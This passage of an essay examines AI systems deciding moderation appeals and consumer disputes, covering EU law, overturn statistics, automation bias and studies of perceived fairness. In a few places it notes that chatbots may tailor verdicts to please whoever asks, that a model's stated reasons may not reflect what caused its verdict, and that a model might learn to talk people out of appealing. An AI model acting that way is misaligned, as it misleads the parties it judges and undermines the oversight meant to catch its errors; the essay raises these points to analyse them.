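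It is unclear how much human work Article 20 requires. A moderator who reads every complaint clearly satisfies it. If a moderator watches a dashboard while a model rejects thousands of complaints, the moderator is supervising in some sense, but the outcome of each complaint looks automated. The article sets no deadline beyond words such as "timely", and it exempts micro and small enterprises, which under the EU's usual definition have fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets.

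If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets a user go to a certified out-of-court body, for free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. But the body can't impose a binding settlement, so a platform that takes part in good faith can still reject the result. The user can also go to court.

These rights apply to moderation decisions, such as a marketplace taking down the seller's listing. The lamp's buyer can't use them to get her $80, because the marketplace's decision about who pays for the crack isn't moderation.

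Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies beyond moderation. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

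Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A permanent ban from the account on which someone runs a business could well be significant enough, but an $80 refund or the removal of one comment probably isn't. The article protects only natural persons, so a seller that is a company can't rely on it. The word "solely" gives operators a reason to put a person in the process, however little she does. The EU's highest court narrowed that loophole in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which concerned a credit-scoring agency. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply to a model's draft that an employee nearly always signs.

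The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) now explicitly covers automated decisions by the independent bodies that settle disputes between consumers and traders out of court. A body that uses automated means in its decision-making must tell the parties in advance, and either party can ask for a qualified, impartial person at the body to review the outcome. These rules also apply to decisions about whether to take a case, but not to purely administrative tasks.

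Of the three, this is the clearest right to a human reviewer, because it doesn't depend on how much is at stake or on whether the first decision was "solely" automated. But the marketplace's own complaints department isn't one of these bodies. Traders can often refuse to take part, and if one doesn't reply by the deadline, the body may presume a refusal and close the case. The right isn't available everywhere yet. Member states have until March 20, 2028 to write the directive into national law and until September 20, 2028 to apply it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 amending Directive 2013/11/EU on alternative dispute resolution*.

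### Rights in practice

Facebook and Instagram users have had the Article 20 right for years, but it hasn't always been much use. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta didn't let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). RTÉ reported that appeals on both services did not appear to let users explain themselves or attach evidence.

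That is a little surprising, because the Oversight Board (2024) had credited Meta with new features that let users explain context, such as satire, that its systems might have misread, and wrote that these were already helping millions of users. Perhaps the features covered only some kinds of appeal.

Meta has now promised to fix this. The European Commission made the company's commitments legally binding on November 30, 2026 and gave it four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will get a text field and can attach up to three files (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*). This could make a difference in a case like Priya's, where one link to Owen's message would settle the matter.

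Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored tracks online censorship, told Ströbele Romero that Meta should explain who reviews the evidence and what part automation plays. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. Other companies have problems with appeals too. KPMG compared the audits that the DSA requires and found that Article 20 was among the articles that most often received negative opinions from auditors.

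### How often appeals succeed

Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since the DSA began to apply, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms reversed 30 percent of those decisions, or almost 50 million.

More recent reports put the overturn rate higher. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the largest platforms' official figures for the second half of 2025. Platforms reversed, fully or partly, 39.1 percent of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed outcomes. The differences between platforms are huge:

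| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a "self-graded error rate". I think this is a mistake, for the reasons in the invented example. YouTube's rate could be low because its first decisions are good, because its reviewers rarely admit mistakes, or because many appeals are hopeless. SHEIN's could be high because it removes products carelessly, or because sellers complain only after correcting their paperwork.

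YouTube also reported about 1.5 million suspensions for repeatedly filing "manifestly unfounded" complaints, roughly one for every five complaints it handled. Some of those suspended were surely wasting reviewers' time, but the suspensions might also deter other users from appealing wrong decisions, and reversal statistics would not include those cases.

A high overturn rate on appeal is compatible with high overall accuracy. Global Dating Insights repeats TikTok's figure that later checks confirmed 97.6 percent of its automated decisions, while users won 46.2 percent of their complaints in the same half-year. If 24 of 1,000 removals are wrong, and all 24 of those users appeal along with 28 others, a reviewer who makes no mistakes would reverse 24 of the 52 appeals, or 46 percent.

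The absolute numbers are harder to reconcile. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in that half-year, while its accuracy claim implies only about 2.3 million wrong automated removals in the following half-year. If the volumes were similar, users won roughly three times as many appeals as the claim implies there were wrong removals. Many complaints may concern other decisions, such as limits on a video's reach. The people who confirmed the 97.6 percent figure may also have been more lenient towards TikTok's systems than the people who heard the appeals.

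### Outside the platform

Very few people take a dispute to an out-of-court body after a platform has decided their complaint. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided. Platforms lost 85.5 percent of the disputes that reached a decision, but most of those losses may have had nothing to do with the merits, so the figure doesn't prove that platforms had been far too lenient in reviewing their own decisions.

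Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) makes this explanation likely. The centre, one of the certified bodies, made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, and users won 88 percent of them. But in 72 percent of all decisions, the platform hadn't sent the content, so the centre found for the user by default without judging whether the platform had been right. In the 2,907 cases where staff could review the content, they overturned the platform 59 percent of the time.

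Even that figure depends on who brings the cases. About two thirds of the centre's reviewed decisions on content that platforms had left up concerned hate speech, and three civil society organisations brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes. These organisations specialise in hate speech and are good at picking posts that break the rules. Reviewers overturned the platforms in 68 percent of their cases, which is evidence that platforms missed many violations but doesn't show how often they miss them.

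The platforms did better on harassment, which is closer to Priya and Owen's quarrel. The centre overturned 17 of 40 decisions to remove content for bullying or harassment, and 29 of 79 decisions to leave it up. These numbers are small, but neither kind of mistake seems rare among contested cases.

Users who win an appeal may still see no change. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, and platforms don't consistently tell it whether they have followed its decisions. Of more than 1,000 decisions in the three organisations' cases, it knew of only "a handful" that platforms had implemented. But TikTok told the centre that it had carried out a decision in favour of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended for hate speech, and Meta restored a Czech photographer's blurred nude about three months after the photographer submitted the dispute.

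Platforms supply content least often in disputes about account suspensions. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150. Meta did so in fewer than 100 of over 4,600. A user who wins by default can still be locked out of her account.

### The Oversight Board on automated enforcement

The Oversight Board can make binding decisions on individual Meta posts, but users can't appeal to it over a disabled account. It considered disabled accounts only when Meta referred a case. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board agreed that Meta was right to permanently ban an Instagram account for threatening a journalist in two posts that put a bullseye over her face.

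The Board was much less happy with the process. Meta found those threats only after the journalist complained to employees she happened to know, and they had to escalate her complaints twice. A target of abuse who knew nobody at Meta would have waited longer. Both defenders and critics of the ban could cite this failure, since a better route for complaints would have protected her sooner and might have given the account holder more chances to change his behaviour.

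The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, mostly from people who had lost accounts and either didn't understand why or thought the reason was wrong. Many wrote that decisions seemed automatic, even on appeal. The commenters chose to write in and couldn't see inside Meta's systems, so their comments don't show how Meta handles appeals in general. Meta stated in March 2026 that people make the final decision on these appeals. Both accounts could be accurate if Meta changed its practice, or if the human review is so brief that users can't tell a person was involved.

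The Board recommends roughly what Priya would need. It wants platforms to give detailed reasons for disabling an account, including the role of automation in the reviews, to let users appeal in writing, and to prioritise human review in "edge cases". It also suggested that Meta's AI assistants could help users understand the rules, provided their answers agree with the actual policies. Edge cases would still be hard to find, because a model that gives a wrong verdict with high confidence won't flag it as one.

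An moderation error can continue even after users win their appeals. In an older case, which The Verge reported in 2022, someone at Meta had added a cartoon of police violence in Colombia to a database of banned images, and software then removed every copy it found. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98 percent succeeded. But Meta left the cartoon in the database until the Oversight Board took the case, so the software kept removing new copies. A language model with a badly worded policy prompt could repeat an error in the same way, so somebody has to look for patterns in successful appeals and fix the errors behind them.

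### Whether reviewers correct the model

A human reviewer is useful only if she notices when the model is wrong. Some of the best evidence on this comes from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent, so expertise gave some protection, but they still misclassified most mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

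Reviewers might do better on appeals than the radiologists did, because the loser has told them that something is wrong and perhaps where to look. The radiologists had no such warning. But radiologists usually give a mammogram more attention than a reviewer gives a comment about a cycle lane.

People don't always defer to AI. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues on news comments, readers rated faulty reasoning much lower when a label attributed it to AI. A reviewer with that attitude would catch more of the model's errors, but she might also reverse good verdicts because they came from AI.

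*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. These experiments predate current models, and most didn't study appeals, where a person sees only contested cases. Still, they give some reason to use human reviewers where people have an advantage, such as in interpreting a quarrel between neighbours who know each other. If Meta's models are better than its staff at recognising fake celebrity accounts, a hurried reviewer could make those decisions worse.

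Lack of time is a large part of the problem. TikTok had about 3,670 moderators for the EU in the second half of 2025, based on figures in Drecksler (2026), and received 15.4 million complaints. If all of them had worked only on complaints for 125 days, each would have had about 34 a day, or 14 minutes per complaint. But moderators also do the first review of posts. If they spent a fifth of their hours on complaints, each complaint would get less than three minutes.

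An operator can make reviewers less likely to approve the model's verdict automatically by having them record their own first. This takes longer than approving a draft and might double the cost of reviewing a complicated file. A cheaper check is to add some files with verdicts known to be wrong to the queue. If reviewers reverse only 20 of 50 such verdicts, they are probably missing most of the errors that users appeal, even if they look diligent. The operator should also include some verdicts known to be correct, because otherwise reviewers who reverse everything will get a perfect score.

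### Appealing to the same model

Sending an appeal back to the model that made the first decision costs almost nothing, but it does little to help the losing party because the errors of the two runs are correlated. If the model misread a clause in the returns policy the first time, it will probably misread it again.

Suppose 600 of the 800 wrong verdicts come from misunderstandings that the model repeats every time it judges the case. The other 200 come from close cases, in which it is equally likely to give either answer, so it also got 200 close cases right by luck. As before, a quarter of the losers who should have won appeal, and so do 5 percent of the other losers.

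Of the 200 appellants who were wrongly judged, 150 had an error that the model repeats and 50 had a close case. A second run corrects none of the 150 and about 25 of the 50. About 10 of the other 460 appellants also had close cases, and the second run changes 5 of their verdicts from right to wrong. The model reverses 30 of the 660 appealed verdicts, and 780 errors remain across all cases, compared with 726 when people heard the appeals.

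The overturn rate is now only 4.5 percent. This shows that the model usually reaches the same decision when it reviews its own rulings, but not that those decisions are right.

Models often change their answer when told that the loser objects, whether or not the objection is sound, so a second run with only that information added isn't a review. Using a different model is better, but Kohli's panel of nine suggests that it will share many of the first model's mistakes, since the panel's nine votes were worth about two independent ones. New evidence helps more. If the first run lacked Owen's message, even the same model could well reach the right answer once Priya supplies it.

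### The case for letting AI hear appeals

The best argument for having AI handle appeals is that most wronged people never appeal. In the invented example, 600 of the 800 didn't. Many more of them might if appealing took one minute and the answer came within another minute.

Suppose 600 of the 800 people the model wrongly ruled against now appeal, along with 1,380 of those it rightly ruled against. The AI reviewer corrects 40 percent of the 600 errors, or 240, whereas human reviewers corrected 60 percent. It also wrongly reverses 5 percent of the 1,380 correct verdicts, or 69. That leaves 800 − 240 + 69 = 629 errors, almost 100 fewer than with human reviewers, because more people appeal.

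This depends on the 40 percent correction rate. When the same model reviewed the same file, it corrected the decisions for only 25 of 200 wronged appellants, or 12.5 percent. At that rate, even 600 such appeals would correct only 75 errors, nearly offset by 69 new ones. So the AI reviewer would need something the first model lacked, such as the user's explanation, the rest of the thread, or instructions to check each fact the first verdict relied on.

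There is some evidence that language models can handle appeals. The Amazon researchers' system for sellers' appeals nearly always agreed with human reviewers, and the ability to request missing information helped. But reviewers can be wrong, and the result covers only 136 cases on one platform. Meta's favourable tests concern first decisions, and a model that does well on these may do worse on appeals, which include a larger share of the cases that are difficult for it.

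Priya would be much better off with a decent answer today than with an excellent one from an out-of-court body in 65 days, as long as she can still challenge the quick answer. An AI reviewer could also write her a specific explanation of why she lost, which would help her decide whether to appeal further.

One option is to let the AI grant appeals alone but require a person to confirm refusals. For large platforms in the EU, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act probably still requires qualified staff to supervise the appeals that the AI grants. This option works well when nobody else loses if an appeal is granted, as with a photographer's appeal over a blurred nude, but badly in disputes between two people. If the AI mistakenly restores a comment containing someone's home address, strangers could go there before a person reviews the case.

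In the lamp example, each refund the AI grants on appeal costs the seller $80. The marketplace could pay these refunds itself, but a human review, at the invented price of $60, would usually be cheaper.

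## Whether people accept the verdict, and whether they should

Suppose the buyer of the cracked lamp loses, reads the explanation and doesn't appeal. She may have thought the decision was fair, or she may not have wanted to spend another evening trying to get $80 back. Even if she thought it was fair, the marketplace may have had no right to let a model decide.

The word "legitimacy" has a descriptive and a normative sense. A decision-maker is legitimate in the descriptive sense if the people subject to it accept its authority, and in the normative sense if it has the right to decide, whether or not they accept it. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues call the descriptive kind "perceived legitimacy" in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022).

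People can accept a decision-maker that has no right to decide, or reject one that does. A marketplace could settle claims by tossing a coin, send every loser a warm and detailed letter, and still have contented customers, while the parties before a scrupulous tribunal could despise it. Experiments and surveys measure acceptance, so the right to decide needs a separate argument.

### What makes a process feel fair

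People judge a decision partly by how the decision-maker reached it. If they think the procedure was fair, they are more likely to accept a result they dislike. The best-known account of why comes from Tom Tyler, an American professor of law and psychology, and has four main elements. In the lamp dispute, the seller would want:

- **voice**, a chance to explain how he packed the lamp
- **neutrality**, the same rules for him as for the buyer, applied to the facts
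- **respect**, meaning courtesy and serious attention to what he wrote
- **trustworthy motives**, a decision-maker who is trying to get the case right and not just to save the marketplace money

A language model can easily provide some of this, since it can read a long reply from every seller and answer politely at any hour. It is harder to convince the seller that the motives behind a decision are good, because the seller has to trust the company that chose the model and wrote its instructions.

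Voice matters partly because it can change the result. But *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) cites research in which people found a process fairer even when their opinions had little influence, apparently because the chance to speak acknowledged them as members of the community. This only works if people feel heard. The paper also cites a study in which speaking up made a process seem less fair when it had little chance of affecting the outcome. If a marketplace gave sellers a text box but left what they wrote out of the model's prompt, they might consider the process fairer only until they found out.

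Reasons help too, especially for losers, who ask for them more often than winners do. People accept specific explanations more readily than vague ones.

People are also more likely to accept a decision from an institution that has already earned their goodwill, which a new AI judge has not. Political scientists call it "diffuse support" when people back an institution despite disliking a particular decision. Pan and colleagues give the example of *Bush v. Gore*, in which the US Supreme Court decided the 2000 presidential election without measurable damage to its standing.

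### John Smith loses his case

Chen and colleagues tested whether people find AI judges less fair than human ones. In September 2020, they had 1,710 Americans each read one story about a man who lost his case. In one story, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, and the retailer's terms required arbitration. In the others, he was refused bail on a drugs charge or got the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

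The researchers varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. The stories described both kinds of judge as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human on average. A hearing and an understandable decision each raised ratings by about 0.3 points. The gap between human and algorithm didn't differ significantly between the three stories, but the overall ratings did. The published estimates work out to about 3.6 for a human arbitrator deciding on a refund in the camera case, compared with about 4.4 for an algorithm that sentenced John to prison. Perhaps arbitration under the retailer's own terms looked biased against John, though the study didn't test this.

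A second experiment in March 2021 used only the bail story and 5,086 people. The gap was 0.58 points, and a hearing and an understandable decision again added about 0.3 points each. The average ratings below are estimates from the study's regression results, on the assumption that the two effects simply add up:

| | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| No hearing, decision hard to understand | 4.4 | 3.9 |
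| Hearing, understandable decision | 5.1 | 4.4 |

An AI judge with both features scores about the same as a human judge with neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". When both judges have the features, the human still scores about 0.7 points higher (bottom row). Offsetting is therefore most promising where people now get a poor hearing from a human, as in many refund disputes, and least promising in courts that already give a good one.

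These stories also set a high standard for "understandable". The judge followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor mattered and what would have changed the result. A paragraph of reasons from a language model doesn't offer that. In *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach found that giving reasons, which is closer to what a model can do, makes public decisions seem fairer.

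To find out why people marked the algorithm down, Chen and colleagues asked about four possible explanations. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap, and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 percent. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12 percent, and about whether John felt he had a voice for only 2 percent. If that is right, people's doubts are mostly about competence, and evidence could change them. But the method can't rule out that some people simply dislike machine judges and so give them low marks for both accuracy and fairness. Participants had already read in the bail story that the algorithm predicted "to a very high degree of accuracy", and many evidently didn't believe it.

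### A brief human check is enough to satisfy people

Most real systems put a person between the model and the decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 participants. A human consulted an algorithm's recommendation on sentencing, bail or arbitration, then made the final decision. This hybrid eliminated the fairness gap overall, even when the human scrutiny was minimal.

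In an earlier study, *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked people about predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. People gave the highest fairness scores to machine predictions with a lot of human involvement and the lowest to decisions made by machines alone.

If a brief human check earns as much approval as a careful one, as the 2026 result suggests, an operator has little reason to pay for the careful one, which is bad for the people it judges. The researchers call this danger "human-washing", meaning that token oversight makes a flawed automated process look acceptable. The public might consider the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator equally fair whether its human arbitrator spent five minutes or five days on the draft.

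The human check closed the gap among white and conservative participants but only narrowed it among Black liberals. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, an announcement of a seminar on the study, adds that the gap was smaller among Black participants than among white ones. Both differences may arise because people who expect less from human judges lose less when a machine replaces one and gain less when a human reviews its work.

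### Algorithms, experts and juries in moderation

Pan and colleagues showed 93 US Facebook users four moderation decisions each and attributed them to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. The posts were real, but the researchers invented the decisions, choosing at random whether to say each post had stayed up, and told participants this only afterwards. Participants answered five questions about each decision, and their answers gave it a legitimacy score from 5 to 25.

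Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. The other differences could be chance. At the end, participants also compared the four processes directly:

| Share of participants choosing each | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
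| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |

Half of the participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial, but about equal numbers called it the most and the least trustworthy. An impartial judge can still make bad decisions. Some participants would accept an algorithm only with human oversight.

Agreement with the outcome mattered more than any of this. Each one-step increase in agreement with a decision raised its legitimacy score by 1.9 points, slightly more than replacing the algorithm with experts did. The effect is probably smaller in everyday moderation, because the researchers picked posts that divided people. But disputes also divide people, and one side nearly always dislikes the result.

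### Verdicts that language models wrote

The experiments on John Smith and on Facebook posts predate ChatGPT, and even participants in the 2026 study were asked about "an algorithm". People who read that word may imagine a risk score or a spam filter, and they may react differently to a language model's verdict that addresses them by name and discusses their photographs in three fluent paragraphs.

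Evidence about text from language models is less direct. In the live chats that Cheng and colleagues studied, people discussed their own conflicts with a chatbot and trusted it more when it took their side. Agreement had a similar effect on Facebook users, but a chatbot can adjust its verdict to suit whoever is asking, while a judge who hears both parties can't please both. On X, raters across the political spectrum scored AI-written notes at least as high as human ones on average, but most raters have no stake in the outcome. Nahar and colleagues found that people were harsher on faulty arguments labelled as AI-written, so a bad explanation might reduce goodwill towards an AI judge more than towards a human one.

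A marketplace could run a much better experiment by assigning small claims at random to a model or an employee, telling the parties truthfully who decided, and recording how many losers appealed, complained or stopped using the site. It should also have outside experts judge a sample of the decisions. Otherwise a drop in appeals could mean either that decisions had improved or that the model had become better at talking people out of appealing.

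### What lawyers tell surveys

Arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't, according to *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), the American Arbitration Association's announcement of its survey with the legal research company Jus Mundi. Using AI may make people trust it, as the title suggests, but lawyers who already trusted AI were presumably quicker to start using it, and comparing users with non-users can't separate the two explanations.

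Both sponsors also sell AI tools. The association's slides, AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), call governance rather than adoption "the core question" and mention "attracting new users". Jus Mundi sells a research assistant called Jus AI, which a company vice-president promotes in Vagenheim (2025), *Twenty Leading Arbitration Experts Put Jus AI to the Test*. A sponsor chooses which results to put in the headline, though that doesn't make the survey's finding false.

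Other surveys are less encouraging. Morae surveyed 850 senior legal professionals for *Only 33% of Legal Professionals Trust the Results of AI-Assisted Legal Work* (2026), and blames the low trust on flawed implementation, not the technology. Morae advises legal departments on technology, so it has an interest in that explanation too.

The *2025 International Arbitration Survey*, run by Queen Mary University of London with the law firm White & Case, found that respondents largely approved of arbitrators using AI for administrative and procedural tasks but strongly resisted its use for tasks that need discretion and judgement. A lawyer who trusts AI to find cases can therefore still object to it deciding a dispute. Fifty-two percent of respondents expected arbitrators to rely increasingly on AI.

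These surveys mostly ask professionals, who have their own interests, and we know much less about what tradespeople and customers think. *AI in arbitration and its effect on juniors in law firms* (Saluja and Chatterjee, 2026) reports two professionals' views from a Singapore conference in August 2026. The arbitration lawyer Oliver Armas approved of tribunals using AI for everything except the decision, because "that's what we're paid for as arbitrators". Alexander Fenner, a lawyer at Boeing, gave the perspective of companies that bring disputes to arbitrators, and saw little benefit in a tribunal using AI without telling the parties.

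### Where a right to decide could come from

Consent is the most obvious reason to accept a model's verdict. If the buyer and seller both agree that a model will settle their dispute, neither can easily complain that it did. But when that agreement is a clause in a marketplace's terms of service, almost nobody negotiates it, and other marketplaces might well have the same clause.

The marketplace could reply that nobody negotiates the clause that lets an employee decide, either. This fairly answers someone who objects only to AI, but it mainly suggests that the marketplace's authority was already weak. Even consent given after a dispute starts, as with the AI Arbitrator, needs a real alternative. If a model can decide today and a person would take three months, the choice is hardly free. Consent also can't cover everyone a moderation decision affects. If Priya had posted the address of someone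 with no account, that person would not have agreed to any terms.

Courts don't need the parties' consent because their power comes from public law, which voters can influence. A marketplace has no such basis for its power, so it needs either better consent from its users or another justification for deciding their disputes.

*Judge AI* offers some support for an alternative view, that whoever decides most accurately should decide. In a simulated appeal, GPT-4o applied precedent correctly and was not influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, a legally irrelevant factor that had influenced 31 US federal judges in the same appeal.

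How accurate a judge seems depends on who measures accuracy and against what standard. Counting GPT-4o as the better judge assumes that following precedent was the right answer. Someone who wants judges to soften a harsh law would rate the same rulings differently. Human judges also vary in whether sympathy sways them, and it didn't sway those in the experiment that *Silicon Formalism* replicated.

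A model's verdicts can also be compared with ordinary opinion. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 language models with human participants on 25 questions about whether something was legally reasonable, and found that the models' answers generally tracked people's. Ordinary opinion is a suitable test for a standard such as "adequate" packing, which depends on what people in general would expect, but a poor one for a factual question such as whether a lamp was cracked.

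A marketplace normally checks its model against labels from its own staff, so it is assessing its own system. It could have an independent auditor check a random sample instead, which would largely solve this problem for questions of fact and clear rules. For questions of blame, the auditor would still have to choose whose opinion counts.

Even perfect accuracy wouldn't give a decision-maker authority over a dispute. A neighbour who knows everything about ceramics may be the best person to say when the lamp cracked, but her expertise doesn't entitle her to take $80 from the seller. Accuracy is better seen as a requirement for a decision-maker that already has authority from another source.

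The argument from reason-giving is based on respect for the parties. Chen and colleagues' 2022 article quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who wrote that law treats people "as though they had a view or perspective of their own". A judge shows that respect by listening to the parties' arguments and answering them. Chen and colleagues add that, on Fuller's account, automated adjudication would be a contradiction in terms if machines couldn't respond to reasons.

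Language models change their verdicts in response to good arguments, but also in response to a new prompt format. Their stated reasons may not be what caused the verdict. Defenders reply that human judges rationalise too, and that the seller can check a stated reason whatever caused the decision. This reply is partly right, but respect also requires that the seller's argument could have changed the verdict. A model can reach a verdict and then write a courteous paragraph about his double box, even if that argument had no chance of changing the outcome.

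An operator can test whether the verdict depends on the seller's evidence about the box by running the case several times with the evidence and several times without it, to allow for chance. If the verdict never changes, either the evidence was too weak to matter or the model didn't use it, and a person can usually tell which. Letting the parties run the test themselves would be more convincing and closer to the flowchart that made John Smith's decision seem fairer, but it would also let merchants find out for free which arguments win.

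The remaining argument, accountability, usually counts against letting a model decide alone. Somebody has to answer for a wrong decision, and a model can't pay damages or lose a licence. The common solution is to have a human sign the decision. The rule against arbitrators delegating their awards rests partly on the same idea.

A person's signature is weak protection if they only approve what the model wrote. Armas's distinction between the decision and everything else doesn't solve this, because an arbitrator can keep the decision for herself and still have very little left to do once software has summarised the evidence, listed the issues and drafted the reasons.

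It may be better to hold the organisation responsible. A marketplace could promise to pay anyone whose case an independent reviewer reverses, and publish how often that happens. It would then lose money when its model is wrong, no matter who signed the decision. For an $80 refund, this seems more useful than a hurried employee's approval. It works less well when money can't repair the harm, as when a removed comment about a vote is restored only after the vote.

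### Too much trust and too little

Legal scholar Anthony D'Amato speculated in 1977 that law might seem more impartial "to the man on the street" if computers replaced judges. The Facebook users who ranked the algorithm as the most impartial process suggest he was at least partly right. Language models also write calmly and mention both sides, but a verdict can seem impartial without being fair. In Kleros's test, a newer version of Claude ruled for Lemon more often than the older one. A customer who lost only because of such a change could still receive a balanced letter, and she couldn't see the pattern from her own case.

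People can also reject a better decision because a machine made it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right in 90 percent of refund disputes and an employee in 85 percent. If 40 of every 100 customers insist on the employee, about two more decisions per 100 will be wrong than if the model had decided them all. Those customers will probably also wait longer. If the model were instead right only 75 percent of the time, and everyone accepted its decisions because it sounds neutral, ten more decisions per 100 would be wrong than if the employee had made them.

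Which mistake is worse depends on the numbers, but misplaced trust is harder to notice. The marketplace can count how many customers distrust the model and ask for a person, but those who wrongly trust it do nothing, so its records don't distinguish them from customers who got the right result. A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model deserves customers' trust.

Telling people how accurate each option is should help with both problems, since doubts about accuracy seem to explain part of the fairness gap. A company's assurance that its model is "highly accurate" probably won't be enough, given how participants responded to the same assurance about John Smith's algorithm. An outside auditor could report error rates for the model and the employees, counting wrongly refused buyers and wrongly charged sellers separately. Those rates would give the lamp's buyer a better basis for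 accepting or rejecting the decision than the tone of the letter.
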